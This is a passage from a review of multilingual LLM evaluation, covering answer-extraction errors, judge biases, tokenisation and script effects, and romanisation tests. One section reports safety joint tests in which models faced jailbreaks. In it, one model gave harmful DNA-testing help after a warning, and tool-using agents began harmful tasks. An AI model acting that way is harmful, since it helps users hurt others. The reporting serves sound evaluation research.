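| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Japanese | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 56.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 18.4 |

For GPT-5 in French, the two corrections together remove 16.4 points of the 17.6-point gap, or about 93%. The new rule alone removes 10 points and the corrected questions alone remove 6. DeepSeek V3 gains nothing from the new rule in French, so it must have written its answers in a form that the old rule could parse.

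For GPT OSS 20B, the corrections remove only 3.6 points of the 22-point gap between English and Swahili, about 16%. Faulty questions can't explain much of the remaining 18.4 points, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 99.2% of the same Swahili problems. GPT OSS 20B is probably much weaker in Swahili than in English.

Averaged over the ten languages, GPT-5's gap falls from 5.4 points to 0.4, while the gap for Gemma 3 12B, a smaller, weaker model, falls only from 10.6 to 6.8. The artefacts therefore made up nearly all of GPT-5's gap and about a third of Gemma's.

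Correcting only the questions would have been misleading in Bengali. It slightly widens Gemma 3 27B's gap, from 53.2 to 56.0 points. The new rule adds 1.2 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's Bengali score with the old questions and 7.2 with the corrected ones. Nine of the 11 models show a similar change. Perhaps the new translations contained more Bengali digits, which the models then used in their answers, making the extraction problem worse.

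#### What the selection of questions affects

The correction process used the models' failures to find errors, so it missed errors that didn't stop the models from answering correctly. For example, most models solved the problem mentioned earlier that contained the wrong day of the week, and someone found that mistake only by reading the question.

The process also partly guarantees high scores for strong models, because each question was revised until they could solve it. If the models failed a correct Telugu question because their Telugu was weak, Gemini's new version might have been easier to understand, hiding that weakness from the results. Human translators could test for this by reviewing a random sample of questions without knowing which ones the models had failed.

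The gains from the new extraction rule don't have this problem, because they also appear with the original questions. For GPT-5 in French, 10 of the 17.6 points are therefore clearly an artefact. Most of the other 6.4 points that disappeared probably are too, because many of the translation errors are obvious, but the evidence is weaker.

This method also requires models that are already good at the task in the target language. In a language like Giriama, where even the best model made many mistakes, a failed question is weak evidence of a bad translation.

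#### What scores near 100% can hide

GPT-5's final scores are 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French, a difference of three questions. Scores this high leave little room for the test to show a gap, even if one exists. A model might understand simple Telugu sentences about apples and prices as well as English ones, but still make mistakes with a Telugu contract or a longer proof. According to the re-analysis, harder benchmarks may still show large gaps.

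MGSM's questions have also been public since 2022, and a model that had memorised some of the English versions would show a wider gap.

### LLM judges and machine-translated text

An LLM judge can treat ১৮ and 18 as the same number, but it has its own biases. For example, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found that LLM judges are more lenient in lower-resource languages.

Judges may also prefer text that reads like a translation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (March 2026) by showing a judge two answers to the same request. One was a human reference text, and the other was the same text after a translation system had translated it into another language and back. The back-translated version's length was within 5% of the original's. The judge saw each pair twice, in opposite orders,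 because judges sometimes favor whichever answer comes first.

The measure ignores pairs where the judge changed its mind. If the judge chose the machine-translated text both times for M pairs and the human text both times for H pairs, then

$$\text{bias} = \frac{M}{M + H}$$

For example, if a judge chooses the human text both times for 130 of 200 pairs, chooses the machine version both times for 30, and chooses differently each time for 40, the bias is 30 / 160, or about 19%.

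In one form of the test, both texts were correct. In the other, the machine version contained an error, such as a false fact, so a good judge should never have chosen it. The following averages are for the second form, with a Qwen3 model as the judge before any extra training.

| Test | High-resource languages | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya (open-ended requests) | 9.1% | 11.1% | 27.2% |
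| Belebele (reading tests) | 8.1% | 9.1% | 12.6% |

On Aya, the figure was 4.5% in English, 11.1% in Nepali, 37.6% in Amharic and 47.2% in Yoruba. GPT-4o's bias was also greater in languages with less data.

These numbers may not show that the judge prefers translated text. A judge that understood no Yoruba would miss the error and choose at random, which would give about 50%, close to the 47.2% measured. A better test would also include pairs with the error in the human text and a correct machine translation. A judge that can't understand the language would do badly on both kinds of pair, while one that prefers translated text would do badly only when the error was in the translation.

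There is some evidence of a real preference. The judge chose the machine version more often when its wording was easier to predict from an English translation, and when the model's internal representation of it was closer to that of English text. But these are correlations, and text that is predictable from English may also be simpler.

If the preference is real, it affects comparisons between models as well as gaps between languages. A model that writes Yoruba like translated English would score higher than one that writes it like a native speaker. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge to rely less on these features, which lowered the figure on Aya by about half in high-resource languages (from 9.1% to 4.3%) but by only about 40% in low-resource ones (from 27.2% to 16.4%). On Belebele, the low-resource figure fell by about 23%, from 12.6% to 9.7%.

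### Judges compared with human graders

Government safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France, the United Kingdom and elsewhere have compared LLM judges with human judges in two joint tests. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tests, which covered ten languages. Two open models responded to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, and to jailbreaks (attempts to trick them into ignoring their safety rules). A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, as did people who knew the language.

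The judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages (English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili), it disagreed on at most 5%.

The amount of training data doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. The tests also differed somewhat between languages. The Cantonese test didn't include jailbreaks, which caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

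The judge and the human grader disagreed most often over replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what kind of hair is needed and how to store it. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the test.

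*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later tested agents that use tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The rates may be higher because the judges had to assess everything the agent did, not just a single reply. For instance, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question, people called this a failure, but the judges sometimes passed it.

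These rates leave out the cases that people marked as impossible to assess. The judges had no such option, so they gave a verdict on those cases too. A benchmark that relied on a judge alone would count these verdicts in its score.

Neither test can separate the judge's errors from differences between human graders. Most languages in the earlier test had only a few graders, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. The Japanese graders may have been stricter than the Malay ones. If two people graded the same replies independently in each language, the builder could compare how often the judge disagrees with each person with how often the two people disagree with each other. A judge that disagrees with each person 15% of the time may be good enough if the two people disagree just as often.

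#### The direction of the errors

Frequent disagreement between the judge and people doesn't necessarily change a score, because wrong passes and wrong fails offset each other. Suppose the judge grades 150 Telugu replies, passing 24 that people would fail and failing 6 that people would pass. It disagrees with people on 20% of the replies but raises the score by (24 − 6) / 150, or 12 percentage points. On 150 English replies, it wrongly passes 9 and wrongly fails 6, which raises the score by 2 percentage points.

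If b is the number of points that the judge adds to a score, the gap it reports is

$$G_L^{judge} = G_L^{human} + b_{en} - b_L$$

In this example, the judge's gap is 10 points lower than the human one (2 − 12 = −10). If human ratings showed a 10-point gap, the judge's ratings would show none, and the model would look as safe in Telugu as in English.

In the agent test, the two judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. This suggests that the same judge could raise scores in one language and lower them in another.

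### The language of the grading instructions

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (May 2026) compared English marking guides with translated ones, using small open models that the researchers had trained as judges. The task and the reply were in Spanish or Basque in both conditions. The main test had 500 tasks, and GPT-4o wrote each reply to merit a particular score from 1 to 5.

The judges agreed better with the intended scores when they received the guide in English. Training with English guides also helped. In tests with English guides, the correlation with the intended scores was 0.73 for judges trained with English guides and 0.56 for those trained with translated ones. Part of that difference may exist because the first group was tested with the same kind of guide it had trained with.

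The researchers also used a test that people had scored and that differed more from the training data. Most of the correlations were similar, and all were low. English guides still produced a lower mean squared error than translated ones, at 2.96 versus 3.46 for judges trained with translated guides and 4.42 versus 5.31 for judges trained with English guides. English guides therefore seem sufficient and often better in Spanish and Basque, but this is weak evidence for Amharic or for large judges without special training.

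The choice of judge probably matters more than the language of the guide. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B's scores correlated with the intended scores at 0.678 in English and 0.388 in Basque, with an English guide both times. After training on English data, a version of Llama already adapted to Basque reached 0.760 in Basque, while ordinary Llama trained on Basque data reached 0.717.

#### Why the judge can have English instructions

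English instructions can be right for the judge even when they are wrong for the model under test. The judge is used only to measure, so the best instructions are the ones that bring its grades closest to those of competent people. If an English marking guide does this for Basque replies, it makes the Basque score more accurate.

The instructions given to the tested model, by contrast, are part of what the benchmark measures, so writing them in English can hide a failure that a Basque user would experience.

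An English guide can still contain English assumptions. Vij and colleagues note that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to be indirect, because an outright no seems impolite. A guide that looks for an explicit refusal could miss these. The Cantonese graders also found that the judge did not account for the regional context. An English guide should therefore describe how speakers of the target language refuse or agree, with examples in that language.

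In the agent test, the judges' instructions were machine-translated into the language of the task. This may have contributed to the high disagreement in Telugu and Hindi, but there was no comparison with English instructions. A benchmark builder can make that comparison with little extra work by having the judge grade the same replies with each version of the instructions and keeping the version whose grades agree better with human grades. The replies used for this choice should not come from the final test.

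### Checks before publishing a score

The scoring program should convert digits and separators before it compares numbers. In Python, a basic version is short:

```python
def to_number(text, thousands, decimal):
    text = "".join(text.split())   # removes all kinds of spaces
    text = text.replace(thousands, "").replace(decimal, ".")
    return float(text)             # also reads Bengali or Hindi digits
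```

A parser that removes spaces and treats the dot as the thousands separator and the comma as the decimal separator turns "2.000", "2 000" and "2.000,00" into 2000. It would misread "2,000" as 2 in a French reply that followed the English convention. The benchmark builder can try both conventions and accept the answer if either result matches the key, as long as they do this in every language and count how often it changes the score. Units such as 万 need their own rule. Asking for digits without separators also helps, but models don't always do so.

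The program should also accept answer labels in both the target language and English, in capital or small letters, and with accented letters stored either as one character or as a letter plus a separate accent. The Basque and Spanish study similarly accepted RESULT, RESULTADO or the Basque EMAITZA before the number in its judges' grades. Multiple-choice tests should accept the target language's own option letters too.

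Each language's score should come with the percentage of replies in which the program found no answer. Suppose a model scores 85% in English with 1% unreadable replies, and 60% in Amharic with 15%. The reported gap is 25 points. If all the unreadable Amharic replies were correct and the English ones were wrong, the true gap would be 10 points. In the opposite case, it would be 26. Because this range is so wide, the builder should fix the extraction rule before trying to explain the gap.

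This count misses answers that the program reads incorrectly. The old MGSM rule returned 2 for "2.000", which looks like an ordinary wrong answer. People who read the language therefore need to check a sample of replies, including some marked right and some marked wrong. (Someone who doesn't read Bengali could easily take the digit ৪ for an 8, although it means 4.)

The audit can also be used to estimate how much scoring errors change the score. If the program marks 20% of the replies as wrong, and reviewers find that 8 of the 50 they checked from this group were right, the program has lowered the score by about 0.20 × 8/50 = 3.2 points. Replies wrongly marked as right raise the score. The English replies need the same audit, because the measured gap between languages depends on scoring errors in both. If an LLM judge scores the replies, the reviewers should grade them before seeing the judge's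 grades.

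## Separating the effect of script from the effect of language

Even with sound scoring, a low score in Amharic or Telugu doesn't show that the model has trouble with the script. Scarce training text, an unrelated language family or a worse translation could lower the score too. Yoruba and Wolof use Latin letters and still had some of the lowest scores in *MMLU-ProX*. To measure the effect of script, a benchmark builder has to change the script while keeping the language and the items the same.

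### How script affects the number of tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single bytes (small units of computer storage). Developers build the tokeniser from a large sample of text by merging sequences that occur often. A common English word such as "plants" usually becomes one token. A Devanagari character takes three bytes, while an English letter takes one. A tokeniser built from text with little Hindi merges few of the Devanagari bytes.

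Here is the earlier question about photosynthesis in three versions:

| Version | Words | Bytes | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which gas do plants take from the air for photosynthesis? | 10 | 57 | 12 |
| पौधे प्रकाश संश्लेषण के लिए हवा से कौन-सी गैस लेते हैं? | 11 | 141 | 81 |
| Paudhe prakash sanshleshan ke liye hava se kaun-si gas lete hain? | 11 | 65 | 33 |

The token counts are estimates from published averages, so the real counts for this sentence could be quite different. Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024), in *ROMANSETU*, measured 7.36 tokens per word for Hindi and 2.98 for romanised Hindi with the tokeniser of Llama 2 (2023). The English estimate uses about 1.2 tokens per word, an average over ten models reported in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), as cited in *The African Language Tax* (2026).

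Some newer tokenisers have largely removed this difference. *5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) found that Bangla took between 0.4 and 1.25 tokens per character in its own script, depending on the model, and about 0.4 when romanised. Romanised text usually has more characters, so with the best of these tokenisers it may need more tokens than the same text in Bangla script.

High token counts can come from the way a tokeniser splits text as well as from scarce training text. Many tokenisers first split text into chunks and never merge across the boundaries. Under a common rule, only letters count as part of a word, but Unicode, the standard list of characters, classes Devanagari vowel signs as marks. The rule therefore splits हवा ("air") before its vowel sign. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compared two tokenisers that differed only in this rule. Nepali took 4.78 tokens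 per word with the letters-only rule and 1.58 with a rule that also allowed marks. Raising the Nepali share of the tokeniser's training text from 5% to 95% changed the letters-only figure by 1.7%. This is an effect of the script itself, though on token counts and not on accuracy. Among the most-downloaded text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face, 63% use a letters-only rule.

A language written in Latin script can still have a high token count. In the European comparison, Greek and Maltese both take about 3.1 tokens per word, although Maltese uses Latin letters.

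### When a token limit lowers the score

Benchmarks often limit the length of a reply in tokens. Suppose the limit is 512 and a model writes a 150-word solution in Nepali before giving its answer. At 1.58 tokens per word, the solution takes 237 tokens and fits. At 4.78, it takes 717, so the benchmark cuts the reply off after about 107 words, before the answer, and marks it wrong even if the reasoning was correct. A limit on the input can have a similar effect by cutting off part of a long passage or leaving room for fewer solved examples.

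There seem to be no published measurements of how many points models lose when the output limit cuts off their replies, but a benchmark builder can easily check. Most model services report whether a reply stopped because it reached the limit. If more than a few did, the builder should rerun them with a higher limit. For example, if a model scores 64% with 12% of its replies cut off, and two thirds of those are right when rerun, its score rises to 72%, so the limit caused eight points of the original gap.

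The simplest correction is a limit so generous that almost no reply reaches it in any language. If cost rules this out, the builder can scale the limit by the number of tokens that parallel sentences need:

$$\text{limit}_L = \text{limit}_{en} \times \frac{T_L}{T_{en}}$$

Here $T_L$ and $T_{en}$ are the token counts of the same sentences in language L and in English. To keep prompts within the input limit, the benchmark builder can use fewer solved examples in every language. But if a real product has a fixed limit, its users also lose answers because of it, and the score should include that loss.

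Some replies will reach the token limit however high it is set. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) found 13 replies in which Qwen3.5-35B repeated a word or phrase until it ran out of tokens. These are failures of the model, so it is worth reading a few of the cut-off replies before blaming the limit.

### Token counts and accuracy

Models often score lower in languages that take more tokens per word. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on five subjects from AfriMMLU. For each combination of model and subject, they fitted a line predicting accuracy in a language from its tokens per word. All 50 lines sloped downwards, but only 24 slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correcting for multiple comparisons. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 points.

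The same result in all fifty lines is weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be, because the lines all use the same languages and questions. The published statistics also imply 17 data points per line, although the study covers 16 African languages. If the extra point is English, which has few tokens per word and abundant training text, it contributed to the slope of every line.

Tokens per word is also a doubtful measure for these languages. A Swahili verb can express the subject, tense and object in one word, so that word may take several tokens even if the whole sentence takes no more than its English translation. Counting tokens per sentence in parallel text would be fairer.

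Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of tokenisation from that of the amount of training data. Their results provide even less evidence about the effect of script, since most of the languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, use Latin letters.

An experiment with English questions suggests that token count alone doesn't determine accuracy. *CyrillicQA* (Thureck and Rüdian, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 a 790-question test about common misconceptions, written in three scripts. The token counts below are the average prompt length divided by the characters per token.

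| Script of the English prompt | Tokens per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 70 | 91.1% |
| International Phonetic Alphabet | 239 | 90.5% |
| Cyrillic | 122 | 82.9% |

The phonetic version needed more than three times as many tokens as ordinary English, with no significant loss of accuracy. The Cyrillic version needed about half as many tokens as the phonetic one, but its accuracy fell by eight points. Thureck and Rüdian suggest that models store knowledge separately for different scripts. A simpler explanation is that the Cyrillic spelling loses information, for example by turning "myths" into "митс", which reads as "mits". The model may also have seen the questions in training, which would have made unfamiliar spellings easier to decode.

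Token counts affect users' costs, whatever effect the counts have on accuracy. Services usually charge per token, so the same text costs twice as much in a language that needs twice as many tokens. Lundin and colleagues estimate that doubling the tokens would quadruple the cost of training a model. This estimate is probably too high, because only part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

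### The same items in two scripts

The cleanest test is to give a model the same items in the same language in two scripts. Suppose it scores 90% in English, 80% in Hindi written in Devanagari, and 75% on the same Hindi items in Latin script. The Hindi score is lower in Latin script, so the 10-point gap between English and Hindi in Devanagari is unlikely to come from the script alone.

#### Experiments from 2024

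Early experiments used romanisation as a way to raise scores. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages*, tested six models of up to 7 billion parameters on languages in non-Latin scripts. A program converted the text to Latin letters, and the prompt contained the original, the romanised version or both. The scores for the three largest models are in that order:

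| Task | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | BLOOM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 66.8 / 67.9 / 66.3 | 69.5 / 71.5 / 67.7 | 65.6 / 66.7 / 70.0 |
| News topics (SIB-200) | 37.2 / 21.6 / 48.5 | 50.6 / 33.2 / 48.6 | 53.5 / 24.3 / 53.2 |
| Bible topics (Taxi1500) | 44.8 / 46.7 / 46.7 | 54.6 / 51.1 / 54.3 | 48.1 / 45.7 / 47.4 |

Romanisation helped a little with names, probably because names often look similar across many languages when written in Latin letters. On news topics, romanised text alone lowered the scores by 16 to 29 points. Llama 2 did best when given both the original and the romanised text, which suggests that romanised text could supplement the original script for this model but not replace it.

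Husain and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 2 7B on five Indian languages, one in the native scripts and one in Latin letters. After instruction training, the romanised version was better at translating from English (46.9 against 37.4 on chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences). It was worse at judging sentiment (82.4 against 88.9) and answering yes-or-no questions (47.0 against 60.0). The study compares two ways of training a model that started with little ability in these languages, so its results can't be used to predict how a current multilingual model will handle romanised text.

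*Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, April 2026), a survey, gives one reason for such mixed results. With an older type of model, writing Uyghur in Latin letters helped because it made the similarities with Turkish visible, but doing the same to Mingrelian hurt because it hid the similarities with Georgian, which the model had already learned in Georgian script. The survey found little work on the type of model now in general use.

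#### Health questions and Bangla dialects

More recent tests mostly show lower scores for romanised text. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) had models sort health messages by urgency in Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. In the controlled part of the study, GPT-4o translated 453 English prompts into each language, in both its native script and Latin script. Five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions in weighted F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

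Khullar and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the spelling, but GPT-4o may have written the romanised versions badly. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, native speakers gave romanised text from four newer models an average of 9.4 out of 12 for Hindi, but only 7.1 for Kannada and 6.9 for Telugu. Khullar and colleagues found that models most often failed to understand the romanised health prompts in these same two languages. Poor romanised text could explain part of the gap and some of these failures.

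Their test with real WhatsApp messages avoids this problem. The native and romanised messages came from different people, so those two groups aren't directly comparable. But the researchers also had GPT-4o convert the romanised messages and then tested the models on them again:

| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Written in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Written in Latin letters | 75.9 | 70.5 |
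| The same romanised messages, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| The same romanised messages, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |

Conversion to native script raised both models' scores, although the messages had the same content. Qwen3 may have gained partly because a stronger model had already interpreted the messages. This can't explain GPT-4o's gain of 4.2 points, since GPT-4o did the conversion itself. Part of the gain could come from corrected spelling, however.

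Jawad and colleagues tested seven models on 600 short texts in Standard Bangla and five dialects. Given a plain request to translate into English, Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.4 BLEU on text in Bangla script and 40.1 on text in Latin letters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 38.0 to 24.6. Script mattered much less when the models judged whether a text was subjective, with Gemini's score falling by 2.6 points and Claude's by 2.2.

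The paper's table shows that five of the seven models translated romanised text better than text in Bangla script when they had to reason step by step, with Claude scoring 7.1 points higher. This contradicts the paper's claim that romanised input did worse in every condition. One of the prescribed steps was transliteration, so the models may have converted the text themselves.

Some of the other figures look unreliable because different models show identical drops, which is unlikely in separate measurements. With solved examples, all seven models lose exactly 2.0 points on the subjectivity task when the text is romanised, and all four models that had extra training lose exactly 12.0 BLEU points on translation.

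Jawad and colleagues attribute much of the loss to distinctions that romanisation destroys. When they converted the romanised text back into Bangla script with fixed rules, the scores did not recover. But fixed rules, unlike GPT-4o with the WhatsApp messages, can't use context to choose between possible words. Jawad and colleagues also tested other spelling systems, and Gemini lost 4.6 points with Avro, the everyday system, and 8.9 with ITRANS. Husain and colleagues describe ITRANS as reversible, so lost distinctions can't explain why it did worst, and unfamiliar spelling is a more likely cause.

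#### Serbian

Serbian is well suited to this kind of test because people regularly write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one into the other with almost no loss.

*Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024) found that every model did better when trained and tested in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The largest gap was 18.5 points, for a small model specialised in Serbian and related languages. The study suggests that this model's 32,000-token vocabulary had too little room for Cyrillic. The gap was smaller for models that had also been trained on Russian text.

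Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, examined the internal features of five Gemma 3 models rather than their answers, using a sparse autoencoder to identify which features were active at the end of each sentence. When the same Serbian sentence was written in two scripts, 58% of the features active in either version were active in both, compared with about 54% for paraphrases in the same script and 28% for unrelated sentences. The overlap between scripts rose from 50% in the smallest model to 65% in the largest. The study used only 30 sets of sentences.

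By contrast, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) used another method and found that native and romanised text shared few internal units, even in Russian, where the models performed almost equally well with both. Low overlap therefore doesn't imply a low score, and the high overlap in Serbian may not mean that models score equally in both scripts. Testing this directly would require giving current large models the same Serbian exam in both scripts, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

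### Latent romanisation

Models sometimes represent a word in Latin letters internally before they write it in another script. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) calls this latent romanisation. It used the logit lens, which shows what a model would write if it stopped before its final layer. When Llama 2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, pieces of the romanised word *darwaza* appeared intermittently in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari form.

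In their survey, Jayakumar and colleagues describe these Latin forms as a bridge between a concept and the word in its native script. They suggest that models may have learned to transliterate internally, but call the evidence "nascent". In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) have since found similar forms in newer Llama and Aya models as they converted words from one script to another. The researchers also switched Llama 3.1 8B's output from Latin letters to Devanagari by replacing the activity of only five of its attention heads.

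The health and Bangla results suggest that romanised questions are usually harder for models to understand. Latent romanisation doesn't imply otherwise, because it concerns how a model produces a word.

### What a two-script test leaves uncontrolled

Changing the script also changes how familiar the text is to the model. A model may have been trained on much more Hindi in Devanagari than in Latin letters, so the difference in its scores combines the effect of the script with the effect of the amount of training text. The same problem arises even with Serbian, which is commonly written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, because the training text may contain more of one script than the other. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train models on equal amounts of text in both scripts.

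Romanisation can also remove distinctions. In casual romanised Hindi, दाल ("lentils") and डाल ("branch") can both be written *daal*. Chinese loses far more distinctions, since many characters share a pronunciation. Romanised spelling also varies, so one converted version of a test represents only one way of writing.

A benchmark builder can reduce these problems by using two romanised versions, one made with a reversible system and one typed by native speakers. The reversible version keeps every distinction in the native script but may differ from the romanised text the model was trained on, while the typed version tests how the model handles ordinary spelling. Other speakers should then try to restore the typed version to native script. If they can't tell which word the writer meant, the item has changed and the builder should leave it out of the comparison. The builder should also keep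 instructions, answer labels and digits the same in every version.

### When romanised input is a fair test

Romanised input is a fair test when the intended users write that way. In Khullar and colleagues' sample of health messages, 82% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages were in Latin letters, but only 39% of the Marathi messages were. A 2014 study cited in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) found that, in one social media sample, native Hindi speakers wrote 93% of their posts in Latin script. A chatbot for such users needs a romanised test, preferably with messages that real users typed. Japanese adults rarely write to each other in Latin letters, so the same test in Japanese would reflect ordinary use poorly.

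If the goal is to measure how well a model reads Hindi in Devanagari, romanising the items means testing a different ability. A higher score on romanised items would not help someone who needs the model to read a Hindi newspaper or a government form. If a program romanises users' messages before the model sees them, the score measures the combined performance of the program and the model, as it does when messages are first translated into English.

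A test that asks for romanised replies also has to check their script and language. Sharma and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash was meant to reply in romanised Telugu, 16.9% of its replies contained Telugu script. Qwen3.5-35B sometimes returned the English source text instead. An automatic measure of similarity to that source gave those copies a perfect 1.0, while the model's actual romanised Telugu averaged 0.67.

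## Testing whether a gap comes from the benchmark or the model

In an invented example, a model solves 225 of 250 mathematics problems in English and 207 of the same problems in Telugu, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. It solves 195 problems in both languages, 30 only in English, 12 only in Telugu and 13 in neither. The 42 problems it solves in only one language are the best place to look for an explanation of the gap.

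### Reading the failed items

As with the MGSM correction, the review should begin with problems that several strong models fail. Someone who reads Telugu should start with the ones these models solve in English, check the problem, the full reply and the answer the program extracted, and record a cause for each failure. It helps to mix in some problems the models solved in Telugu, without saying which, because people who expect a fault tend to find one.

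The 12 problems that the model solved only in Telugu should be checked too, since the English version may be the faulty one. In a study of translation errors, Thellmann and colleagues found an English science question with "plants" instead of "planets", and the German translation kept the mistake. A translator who corrects such a mistake without reporting it makes the item easier than the original, which narrows the gap.

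Suppose the reader finds that bad translations or scoring errors caused 11 of the 30 losses and none of the 12 gains. Removing those 11 problems leaves 19 losses and 12 gains on 239 problems, and the gap falls from 7.2 points to 2.9. Checking only the losses would have shrunk the gap even if faults were just as common among the gains.

### Changing one component at a time

Reading items is a poor way to find a fault that makes every item slightly harder, such as an awkward instruction. To find one, the builder has to change one part of the test and keep the items, model version and settings the same. Changes that reuse saved replies should come first because they don't require running the model again.

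| Component | What to change | New replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Apply a second extraction rule or a more lenient match | None |
| Token limit | Raise the limit for replies that reached it | A few |
| Instructions | Use English and native versions, with several wordings of each | All |
| Names in code or tools | Use neutral names or translated descriptions | All |
| Translation | Have someone else translate the same items | All |
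| Script | Write the same text in another script | All |

As with scoring, the builder should make the same change in English wherever it applies.

Running the unchanged test twice is also worthwhile, because a model may not give the same answers each time. In *P-MMEVAL*, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of items a model solved in English that it also solved in another language. In the Telugu example, that share is 195 of 225, or 87%. If a second English run missed 5% of the problems that the first run solved, up to 5 of the missing 13 percentage points could be ordinary variation between runs.

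This share also depends on the language the test was originally written in. On tests written in English, Zhang and colleagues found that Spanish and Portuguese had some of the highest shares. On a logic test written in Chinese, Chinese often had the highest share and Portuguese dropped to the middle or below. Only one test was originally in Chinese, so its subject may also have contributed to the difference.

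### Crossing two components

Changing one part at a time can mislead if the effect of one part depends on another. The builder then needs all four combinations of the two parts. Let $S_{00}$ be the score with neither change, $S_{10}$ and $S_{01}$ the scores with one change each, and $S_{11}$ the score with both. The interaction is

$$I = (S_{11} - S_{01}) - (S_{10} - S_{00})$$

If it is zero, the first change has the same effect with or without the second.

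The MGSM results in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* contain such an interaction. For Gemma 3 27B in Bengali, the new extraction rule added 41.2 points on the old questions and 47.2 points on the corrected ones, an interaction of 6 points. How much the old rule lowered the model's score therefore depends on which set of questions is used, and a report should give both figures.

Crossing makes sense only for parts that could plausibly affect each other, such as the instruction and response languages in MTM-Bench or the request and tool description in the Arabic tool experiment.

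### Biases that change the ranking of models

A bias can shift scores without changing which model ranks first. The invented example below compares two models on the same Hindi items, with instructions in English or Hindi.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal bias:** English instructions | 80% | 75% | +5 |
| **Equal bias:** Hindi instructions | 74% | 69% | +5 |
| **Unequal bias:** English instructions | 80% | 75% | +5 |
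| **Unequal bias:** Hindi instructions | 70% | 73% | −3 |

With the equal bias, both models lose 6 points when the instructions change to Hindi. Model A scores higher either way, but using the wrong instructions would throw off the measured gap between Hindi and English by 6 points. With the unequal bias, Model A loses 10 points and Model B loses only 2, so which model scores higher also depends on the instructions.

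Something similar happened with MGSM in Bengali, where Gemma 3 12B beat the larger Gemma 3 27B by 74.0% to 45.2% under the old extraction rule. Under the new rule, the larger model won by 86.4% to 80.8% on the same questions and replies. The larger model had evidently used Bengali digits more often.

The language of the instructions can also affect some models more than others. *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a test of whether models recognise false statements in Indian languages, found that accuracy was lower with native-language prompts than with English ones. The drop was smaller for the Indian models Krutrim2 and Navarasa-2.0 than for other models of similar size. A test with only English prompts would therefore hide part of these models' advantage for people who write in Hindi or Odia.

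The stable rankings in the study of translation errors can't rule out such effects, because its formula assumed an equal bias.

#### When judges differ by language

An LLM judge can introduce a bias that varies by language. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models grade the same work on 55 software tasks, using judging prompts in eight languages. For 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, which judge gave the higher scores depended on the language. GPT-4o scored the work 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English, but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o as the judge would therefore raise the English score by about 47 points relative to the Spanish one.

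Mahmood and colleagues remove these differences without human grades. Let $\bar S_{L,j}$ be judge j's average score in language L, $\bar S_j$ its average over all languages, $\bar S_L$ the average of all judges in language L, and $\bar S$ the overall average. They subtract

$$\hat\beta_{L,j} = \bar S_{L,j} - \bar S_j - \bar S_L + \bar S$$

from the judge's scores in that language. The judges' order then becomes much more similar across languages, but the subtraction is designed to do exactly that. The better evidence comes from a separate test with human preferences, where agreement with people rose from 68.7% to 76.6%.

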